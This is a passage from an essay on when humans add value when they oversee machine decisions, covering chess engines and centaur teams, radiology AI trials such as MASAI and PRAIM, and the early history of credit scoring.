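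Reviewers recover from fatigue after a rest, but the work may also weaken their skills in ways that last. A doctor who sees only the cases an algorithm finds difficult gets no practice on ordinary ones, and one who only approves results gets little practice at reaching them. An estimate of c from people who used to do the whole job will probably be too high a few years later. Retesting reviewers, with some cases shown without the machine's answer, would reveal the decline.

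A better machine makes this harder. Someone who reads 100 outputs a day will see about five errors if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, but only about one if it is wrong 1% of the time. Bastani and Cachon's study of contracts, as summarized by Qi and Wang, found that giving people an incentive to stay vigilant can become harder as AI becomes more reliable. As the error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the ratio a reviewer needs would rise from 19 to 99, while the reviewer would have less reason to pay attention.

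## Chess: human players, human-machine teams and engines alone

Chess is a good place to track claims about what only humans can do as machines make fewer errors, because players have always recorded who won. Since 1950, people have believed first that playing chess well requires thought, then that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone, and then that a person with a program would beat a program alone.

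### A test of thought

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) explained how an ordinary computer could play a decent game. It couldn't work through every possible game, since at a million lines of play per second the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. Instead, Shannon's program would look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached. A queen counted 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for things like freedom of movement. The program would assume the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. In his example, White has three moves, which lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White chooses the first.

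Shannon wrote that problems like chess needed "something of the nature of judgement", not just a fixed calculation. His scoring formula was a rough substitute for predictive judgment, because it estimated who was likely to win. He added that most people thought skilful chess required thinking, so a good program would force them either to admit that machines could think "or to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

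In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligent behavior depends on human abilities that digital programs lack, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the accidental. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus answered, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," and noted that a program Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

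Two years later Dreyfus played MacHack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. Chess.com's *MacHack Attack* attributes to him the claim that no program could beat a ten-year-old, but his remark about the ten-year-old was a report of one game. His claim about amateurs was roughly right for 1965, although the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* credits a program by MIT students with beating amateurs by 1962. Greenblatt then added fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge of chess, and his program played far better than earlier ones. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), so the loss does little to weaken his wider argument. Simon's forecast was wrong by thirty years.

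Dreyfus's remark about amateurs described the programs of his day, but Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* offered a guess about what chess itself demands, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could "will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one of them might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

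### Deep Blue and the AI effect

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. He narrowly beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. Deep Blue won by evaluating about 200 million possible moves a second. It had nothing like general intelligence and, as Davis pointed out, couldn't have determined whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

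Many people then restricted their concept of thinking, as Shannon had expected. Kasparov wrote in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that Deep Blue was intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". Hofstadter said in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He didn't think it showed how people play.

Davis conceded after the 1996 match that events had disproved Hofstadter's guess, but thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that the essential point would hold even if a later program could beat a player who used this ability, so no chess result could have counted against it.

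The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that once a program can do something, people stop treating it as evidence of intelligence. This pattern is now known as the AI effect. In his book, Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the maxim that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Santoro and Monin's participants rated distinctively human traits as more essential after reading about AI, which may be a similar response.

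The redefinition was partly justified, because in 1997 people learned that a machine can play superb chess while understanding nothing else, which many had not expected. But who should choose the moves depends on whose moves win more often, not on whether the machine thinks.

### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

After Deep Blue, the common claim became a narrower one, that a person and a program together would outplay either alone. Kasparov tried this in León, Spain, in 1998, in a format he called advanced chess. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC running chess software beside the board. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier.

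Kasparov felt that because the machine did the calculating, he could concentrate on strategy, and creativity mattered more. The score better fits his other observation, that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in tactics, but six games are too few to prove either claim.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Kasparov reports that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. If the player would have lost to Hydra without the laptop, this was complementarity. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament. Kasparov attributed their success to skill in "coaching" the machines, and concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

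That lesson appeals to managers because it means staff with a good procedure for using the machine need not be better than it at the job. But it comes from one event, which later accounts have exaggerated. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* turns it into a rule that mixed teams are "almost universally better" than people or machines alone. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, dates the tournament to 1995, before Deep Blue had won. Collins also quotes Kasparov's later, much bleaker view that, after a few years of struggle for supremacy between people and chess machines, it was "game over" for the contest.

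### What the person on a team did

Chess players call human-machine teams centaurs, and the human is responsible for overseeing the engine (a program that analyzes positions and finds moves). Much of the work comes before the game. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, describe people choosing an engine, tuning its settings and building the databases it uses. Some tune it to exploit a weakness in the opponent's engine.

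During the game, the person can direct the search. An engine can't examine every line to the same depth, so a player who suspects that a sacrifice will bring an advantage much later can enter the move and let the engine search from there. When two engines recommend different moves, the person has to choose one or override both.

Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes such an override. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. In one game, the engines of the time favored castling, which would have given Edwards an extra pawn in the endgame. But the pawn would have been worthless, because his opponent could have drawn by blockading the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and eventually won.

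The engines had all the facts, since the whole position was on the board, but they couldn't search far enough to show that the pawn didn't matter. Edwards's advantage could therefore disappear as soon as engines got better at evaluating the same position.

### Which skills decided the games

Krakowski and colleagues collected games from all the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017. They identified 112 players who also had records in conventional chess, and compared how these players did in each format. In engine tournaments the program plays by itself, but people choose and tune it.

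| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each player's turn | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Did the person's chess rating predict wins? | Strongly | No | No |
| Did the person's past results with engines predict the outcome? | Not tested | Yes, more wins | Yes, fewer losses |

In conventional games, a player rated about 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. When players used engines, that advantage almost disappeared. The strength of the engine didn't predict results either, probably because everyone could get a good one cheaply or for free.

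Players whose earlier record in centaur chess was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. The equivalent record in engine tournaments reduced the risk of losing by about 8 points, but that estimate is based on only 122 games and was no longer statistically significant in a subset of 74.

Skill at using engines had little to do with skill at chess. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and those six averaged 1,994, just short of the 2,000 that American chess requires for the title of "expert". The findings also held for the first few centaur seasons, when much stronger players were still taking part. Centaur chess therefore gives organizations a reason not to automatically appoint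 their best practitioner to oversee a machine.

These results do not show whether centaurs were better than engines alone, because the two never played each other. The 7.6 points compare one team with another, and the same figure could arise if most people made their engine slightly worse and the best players interfered least. Testing this would require entering the same engine on the same hardware with and without a person. Krakowski and colleagues also searched extensively for how people add value in engine tournaments but found no explanation, possibly because players keep their settings secret.

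The Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities* nevertheless presents the study as a reason to pair data science with "quintessential human skills such as creativity, empathy, and interpersonal communication". The researchers measured players' results with engines and did not measure their empathy.

### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

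The data end in 2017, and engines have improved a lot since. AlphaZero, which used a neural network, beat the leading engine Stockfish in laboratory tests, and free engines soon adopted neural networks too. Correspondence chess gives a rough idea of how the human contribution has changed, because its players have time to question every engine recommendation.

Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd, which began in 2020, with a margin of two, and owed one win to a clerical error. He writes that strong events now regularly finish without a win. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member observed that only the last-placed player in that final had won or lost more than two games. The member ran a couple of that player's losses through Stockfish and found the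 final positions even, so something other than bad moves probably decided them. Another member recalled a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game, which isn't an official count but agrees with Edwards's account.

Draws also become more common when people play better. In the first world championship match, in 1886, 75% of games had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games did, according to The Spectator Australia (2022), and the share is even lower in matches between engines. A run of draws suggests that the people overseeing the engines have very little left to add, because an engine that hardly ever gets into a losing position leaves almost nothing to correct. It does not prove that they are useless, since two equally good overseers would also tend to draw.

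Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the same final shows how small a human player's advantage over the engines had become. Edwards had a four-step plan to force Osipov's pawns forward, which would take more moves than the engines could look ahead. He needed 37 moves to get a single pawn to the square he wanted. He thought he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another route, and the game still ended in a draw.

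If Edwards is right about the timing, players could still win games by overriding the engine more than twenty years after Deep Blue beat the world champion. People therefore remained useful as overseers for some time after machines became better than any person at chess. Their contribution then shrank within a few years, but the lesson people still quote dates from 2005. The federation has kept the human players, and at its 2023 congress it considered a new tiebreaker to make events more competitive.

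### How far chess resembles other work

Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined. Players on a centaur (human-machine) team don't have to decide whether checkmate is a good outcome, or answer for the result as a doctor might to a patient's family. They need judgment only in the sense of prediction, so chess is a clean test of whether people predict better than machines, but it doesn't test the other reasons for keeping a human involved.

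Chess also gives a quick result that everyone accepts, so a player who overrides an engine and loses finds out within the same game. Yet people kept repeating the 2005 lesson long after the evidence had changed. I expect mistaken beliefs to last longer in offices, where people usually don't learn how the rejected choice would have turned out.

The biggest difference is in what information each side has. Kasparov calls chess "a 100 percent information game", since both players always have all the data. A person has no extra information to contribute, so a better search can eventually replace everything the person adds. Krakowski and colleagues contrast this with the fragrance industry, where some perfumers stayed involved after AI arrived. Machines took over part of the perfumers' problem solving but could not smell a fragrance and predict the feelings it would arouse, and faster calculation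 would not have given them a sense of smell.

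## Radiology: who reads which images

A chess engine has all the facts about a position, but an algorithm that reads chest X-rays often has only the X-ray. The radiologist may also know whether the patient has a persistent cough. Without one, a white patch on the lung is more likely to be cancer. Radiologists might therefore still add something even after machines get better at reading the image. How much they add seems to depend on which images they read and whether they see the machine's answer before deciding.

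### Hinton's advice

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said, "We should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

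Hospitals did not take the advice, and they would probably have regretted taking it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the number of practicing radiologists has kept rising, and demand still outpaces capacity, partly because new technology leads to more scans. Keen reported for *Healthcare in Europe* that Nancy Pham, a radiologist at Stanford, described the same shortage at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Hospitals have also been slow to adopt AI. The Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar called its use in American radiology "surprisingly low" in RSNA's 2025 article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

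The profession's usual reply to Hinton is that reading images is only part of the job. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that radiologists are valuable because they combine images with clinical information, advise other doctors, perform procedures and make judgments when the answer isn't obvious. This is true, but many radiologists still spend most of the day reading and reporting. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Jeff Chang puts reporting at 75 to 80% of a radiologist's day, though he co-founded a company that sells report-writing software and so has a commercial reason to prefer a high figure. The other duties give hospitals a reason to employ radiologists, but they don't show that a radiologist has to read every image.

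### Why a more accurate machine did not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when 227 professional radiologists can see the predictions of an AI that is better than most of them. The researchers first circulated the results in July 2023 and have since revised the paper.

The radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, assessed chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. For each condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and recommended whether to follow it up. Five chest specialists at another hospital assessed the same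 patients, and the researchers used their average opinion as the right answer.

The AI was CheXpert, which researchers had trained on about 224,000 X-rays without any clinical history. An earlier version had matched or beaten Stanford radiologists on five conditions by 2019, within the five years Hinton gave.

For the two broad conditions in the main analysis, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers. They moved their estimates about 18% of the way towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers, a small gain that shows radiologists can use information outside the image.

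The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes radiologists made when combining the AI's evidence with their own.

One mistake radiologists made was to give the AI too little weight. If a prediction by itself should triple the odds that a patient has a condition, the estimates imply that a typical radiologist would raise the odds by only about a third. This wastes some of the AI's value, but on its own it would not make radiologists less accurate.

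The radiologists' more damaging mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. A radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow should expect the AI to give a high probability of disease, so a middling one is a reason for doubt. Radiologists tended to count a middling prediction as further evidence of disease, and became more confident when they should have become less so.

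Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, counting $10 for the radiologist's time. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction, but when it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing the prediction. The best rule therefore gave most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to both. For airspace opacity, the white patches that can mean pneumonia, the AI should decide nearly every case if missing it costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction.

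The researchers calculated this rule from the experiment's data and did not test it on new patients. It also covers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist looks at an X-ray for anything that might be wrong. The specialists' average opinion, which the study used as the right answer, could also be wrong, although the main results held when the researchers tried several other definitions.

Later papers have reanalyzed the data without repeating the experiment. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) widened the comparison to 15 findings, and average accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate on their own, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI. This fits Fügener and colleagues' work on metaknowledge, in which people delegated badly because they did not know which answers they had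 got wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

The finding still rests on one group of radiologists and an algorithm from 2019. A much better AI would strengthen the case for letting it decide more images alone. It is harder to guess whether radiologists would make better use of its advice, because their mistakes were about how to combine evidence, not how good the AI was.

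### Following wrong advice

Radiologists can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and co-workers in Cologne published an experiment in which radiologists assessed mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse on the images with wrong suggestions, and the least experienced had the largest drop in performance.

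In a working hospital, it is hard to tell whether a radiologist was right to agree with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and displays an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these detections in the first year and 12% in the second.

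The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it. The data fit both explanations, because nobody independently established who was right when a radiologist and the AI disagreed. A few patients had another scan within 30 days, but these scans don't settle who was right the first time. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 54% of the later scans showed no clot. The first diagnosis could have been wrong, or treatment could have dissolved the clot. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI arrived, which is reassuring, but they are not sensitive enough to reveal a modest number of missed or wrongly diagnosed clots.

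After years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's detections, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been right about how far to trust it. A hospital could find out who was by asking specialists to review a random sample of the disagreements without telling them which answer came from the AI.

Another possible remedy is for the software to suggest when radiologists should rely on their own assessment. Manisha Bahl of Harvard and her colleagues tested a system that does this by labeling some of its mammogram predictions as uncertain. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was above 90% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. But a common measure of overall accuracy did not differ significantly,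 and Bahl wants larger studies before drawing conclusions.

### One reader or two

Breast screening programs have gone further in changing who reads which images. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but most women screened do not have cancer, so most second readings do not change the result.

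The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to choose which mammograms should get the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives the cutoff that determined the number of readers. AI-supported screening worked like this:

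1. The software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. If the score was 1 to 9, one radiologist read them.
3. If the score was 10, two radiologists read them.
4. In either case, the software marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

As a result, radiologists did 44% less reading, or about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. The cancer detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

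| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. They are the main test of whether removing a reader was safe, because they include the cancers that screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse,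 and they did.

The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity. Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early may well have helped.

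The trial is good evidence that most women don't need a second radiologist if the first one has AI support. It does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right images for double reading and how much from the marks on the images. And since a radiologist read every mammogram, it does not show what would happen if no radiologist did.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI without radiologists. The AI alone led to about 2% fewer cancer diagnoses than two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Radiologists still discussed the suspicious cases before recalling anyone for more tests.

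### Images the AI calls normal

Germany's PRAIM study directly estimates what radiologists add when they read mammograms that an AI has already called normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, from the German company Vara, tagged 57% of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists if they had cleared an image it rated highly suspicious. German rules required two radiologists to read every mammogram, including those tagged normal. If either saw something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

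Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for images already tagged as normal, which made the groups hard to compare. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' habits, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. Vara's staff also took part in the research. PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI on whether AI improves screening, but it has much more detail about what the radiologists did.

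In the AI group, the results split as follows:

| | Tagged normal by the AI | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,905 | 9,698 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 95 | 6 |

By reading the images tagged as normal, radiologists found about 1% of the group's cancers and gave 1,885 women a false alarm. Each reading took 39 seconds on average, so reading all these images twice would take roughly 170 hours for each cancer found. Radiologists could almost certainly have found more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere, such as on the images the AI was unsure about.

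The radiologists may have found so few partly because they had seen the tag. In the comparison group, where they submitted their reports without the AI software, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 images that the AI had classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 in the AI group. The numbers are small, the groups were not random, and some radiologists in the comparison group had seen the tag in their work list before they switched software. But the rate was lower in the AI group, as one would expect if the word "normal" discouraged people from looking closely. Eisemann and colleagues themselves suggest that the tag may reduce recalls through automation bias. If radiologists are meant to catch the AI's misses, the tag should probably be hidden from them.

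Human decisions changed far more outcomes at the conferences. In the AI group, radiologists discussed 32,341 women and recalled 11,603 for tests. Recalling every woman discussed would have nearly tripled that number. Radiologists also accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

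Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% less to read. Compared with the AI group's actual results, this approach would have missed 20 more cancers and given 1,885 fewer women a false alarm. People would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each early diagnosis, however good the software, as they do with the biopsy threshold for lung scans.

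The 20 cancers are also a minimum, because a cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed does not appear in these figures until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

Proposals from 2026 would leave low-risk images to AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a proposal from Norway in which radiologists would read only the scans that an AI classifies as high-risk. On 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that Vara received European certification in September 2026 to report normal mammograms in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist.

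### The case for separate roles

In July 2025 Rajpurkar, who had worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in an editorial in the journal *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should have separate responsibilities. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes three ways to do this. The AI could prepare the case, for example by collecting the patient's history, before a radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist could interpret the image first and have the AI draft the report. Or a hospital could divide the cases, with some handled entirely by AI, some entirely by radiologists, and the rest by both.

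The chest X-ray experiment mainly supports dividing the cases between AI and radiologists, because it did not test having AI collect histories or draft reports. Having both read every image could also take longer. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of RSNA, told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which detections are false. In the experiment, AI predictions made radiologists about 4% slower. Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he has a stake in the outcome, but the experiment's data are public and others have checked parts of the analysis.

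Rare findings are a serious objection to letting software clear scans alone. The embolism software in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study reports only whether there is a clot. A radiologist checking the scan for a clot may also notice a tumor, but nobody would look for one if the hospital relied on the software alone. A program that reads for many conditions reduces this problem, but it will have trained on few examples of the rarest ones, and ordinary tests include too few of them to measure its accuracy well. Breast screening is an easier case than a chest scan because it looks for one disease.

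Performance can also change after a hospital buys new equipment, sees different patients or installs an update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian comparison, found that a newer version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with an older version. The update was an improvement, but under MASAI's rule it would also have changed which women got a second reader, without anyone deciding to make that change. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, the radiologist Warren Gefter objects that autonomous reading would need reliable real-time methods for detecting such drift, "which, frankly, do not exist currently".

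Having radiologists read everything is an expensive way to detect drift, and if they defer to the AI, they may miss the drift anyway. A hospital could have them read a random sample of the images that the AI has cleared, without seeing its answer. But at PRAIM's rate of about one or two cancers per 10,000 images tagged as normal, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none that radiologists could find. Sampling would reveal a serious failure quickly but would take a long time to reveal a slight decline.

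RSNA's article lists liability among the concerns that have slowed the adoption of AI. If a radiologist misses a cancer, a court can ask whether another competent radiologist would have seen it. If no radiologist looked at the image, the patient has to bring a claim against the hospital that chose the software and its threshold, or the company that sold it. But a radiologist who has 16 seconds for an image tagged as normal (the median in PRAIM) may be much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone, who take the blame for a decision that the system largely made.

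Junior doctors need practice, and AI would take over many of the images they learn on. Wu points out that experienced radiologists have seen thousands of normal images and know when something doesn't look right. She warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees who have AI from the start never develop some skills. She proposes letting them interpret an image before they see the AI's assessment. They could do this on images that the AI has already cleared, so a hospital could keep training them without making every patient wait for a human reading. Someone experienced would still have to review their answers.

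### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

Chest X-rays are the other area where companies have tried to remove the human reader. In 2022 the European Union cleared Oxipit's ChestLink to report on them without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. ChestLink reports only the images it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to people.

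A 2023 study compared ChestLink with radiologists' reports on 1,529 patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* says the software identified 99.1% of abnormal X-rays. It achieved this by leaving most X-rays to radiologists. Even among outpatients, who are more often healthy, it could report only 11.6% of X-rays by itself, and the researchers wanted radiologists to review those too in the next trial, according to an RSNA press release.

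The lead researcher, Louis Lind Plesner, and his group later used an AI tool to examine X-rays of 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals, RSNA also reported. Depending on how cautiously they set it, the tool could correctly rule out disease in about a quarter to a half of the unremarkable X-rays. It made fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports, but its mistakes tended to be more serious for the patient. A hospital would therefore prefer the tool if it only counted errors, but might not if it weighed them by harm.

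Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued at RSNA's 2025 meeting that interpreting chest X-rays no longer requires a medical degree and that having a radiologist check the AI each time is redundant, as Klenske reported in RSNA's *Daily Bulletin*. His reason was that doctors now use these X-rays mainly to manage a known disease or to check that a procedure worked, such as placing a feeding tube. His argument may hold for confirming where a tube has gone, but it is less convincing for a patient with an unexplained cough, where the X-ray is still part of the diagnosis.

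Other radiologists are less willing to give up the task, even when AI writes acceptable reports. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which 88.4% of AI-written reports met a standard criterion of acceptability, a rate similar to that of radiologists' reports. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed still did not think the AI's reports reliable enough to replace their own. They had some reason for doubt, since the AI's reports more often needed revision and raised more false alarms, though they also caught more of the abnormalities that needed attention.

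### Who may sign the report

European certification allows a company to sell a product for a stated purpose, but other rules determine whether a hospital may let it read images without a doctor. EU radiation-protection law makes a qualified practitioner clinically responsible for each medical X-ray, including the evaluation of its result. A doctor responsible for a whole service might satisfy this law without opening every image, but a cautious hospital lawyer could easily conclude otherwise. National screening rules can be stricter. Germany's binding guideline required two radiologists when PRAIM took place, and Vara's new certificate does not by itself change what a screening program requires. The oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act, which do not apply yet, do not specify that a doctor must read each image.

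The United States relies more on human readers. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly cleared imaging AI as an aid to doctors. For example, a product it cleared in September 2026 marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)).

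Companies are developing software that drafts whole radiology reports. The FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a tool from Aidoc in June 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and to another from Harrison.ai in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This status speeds up the agency's review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

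A radiologist who signs such a draft has seen the machine's answer before giving an opinion. That arrangement was rarely the best one in the chest X-ray experiment, though Agarwal and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to generative AI. Hospitals could test whether it does by having radiologists read some images before the draft appears.

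## Credit: loan officers, scores and overrides

Lending provides some of the best evidence on human reviewers, including experiments that randomly assigned applications to a person or a machine. Lenders know within a few years which borrowers repaid, whereas hospitals often can't tell whether a radiologist was right to overrule an AI. However, lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

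### From character to points

Early in the twentieth century, American bankers taught that credit depended on a borrower's character, capacity to repay and capital. Loan officers judged character largely from what they knew of a borrower's family, job and reputation in town. These judgments drew on real experience but left room for prejudice, because a banker could easily think people like himself were more reliable.

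Some of this judgment was easy to write down. During the Second World War, finance companies were losing credit analysts to military service, so they had the analysts write down their rules of thumb for less experienced staff. In 1941 the economist David Durand compared good and bad loans statistically to see which facts about borrowers predicted repayment. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the company now known as FICO in 1956. Two years later they offered to build scoring systems for 50 large American lenders, but only one replied.

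A scorecard gives points for facts such as years in a job or owning a home. Facts that were more common among past borrowers who repaid earn more points. The lender adds up the points and approves applicants whose total reaches a cutoff.

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of default is 10%, so it would set the cutoff at the score where about one borrower in ten defaults. A manager who wants the business to grow might set it lower and accept some losses. As with the biopsy threshold, a better prediction would not determine where to set the cutoff.

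Early scorecards worked for routine consumer loans, where a lender had thousands of similar cases to learn from. People still decided applications with few precedents: those from small firms, applicants with "thin files" (little or no credit history), and anyone whose circumstances did not fit the form.

The belief that lending needs people lasted a long time. An article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014) defended loan officers against an automated model that used more than 700 facts about each borrower. Its author conceded that machines had beaten experts at chess, but called lending "one area where man can still beat the machines".

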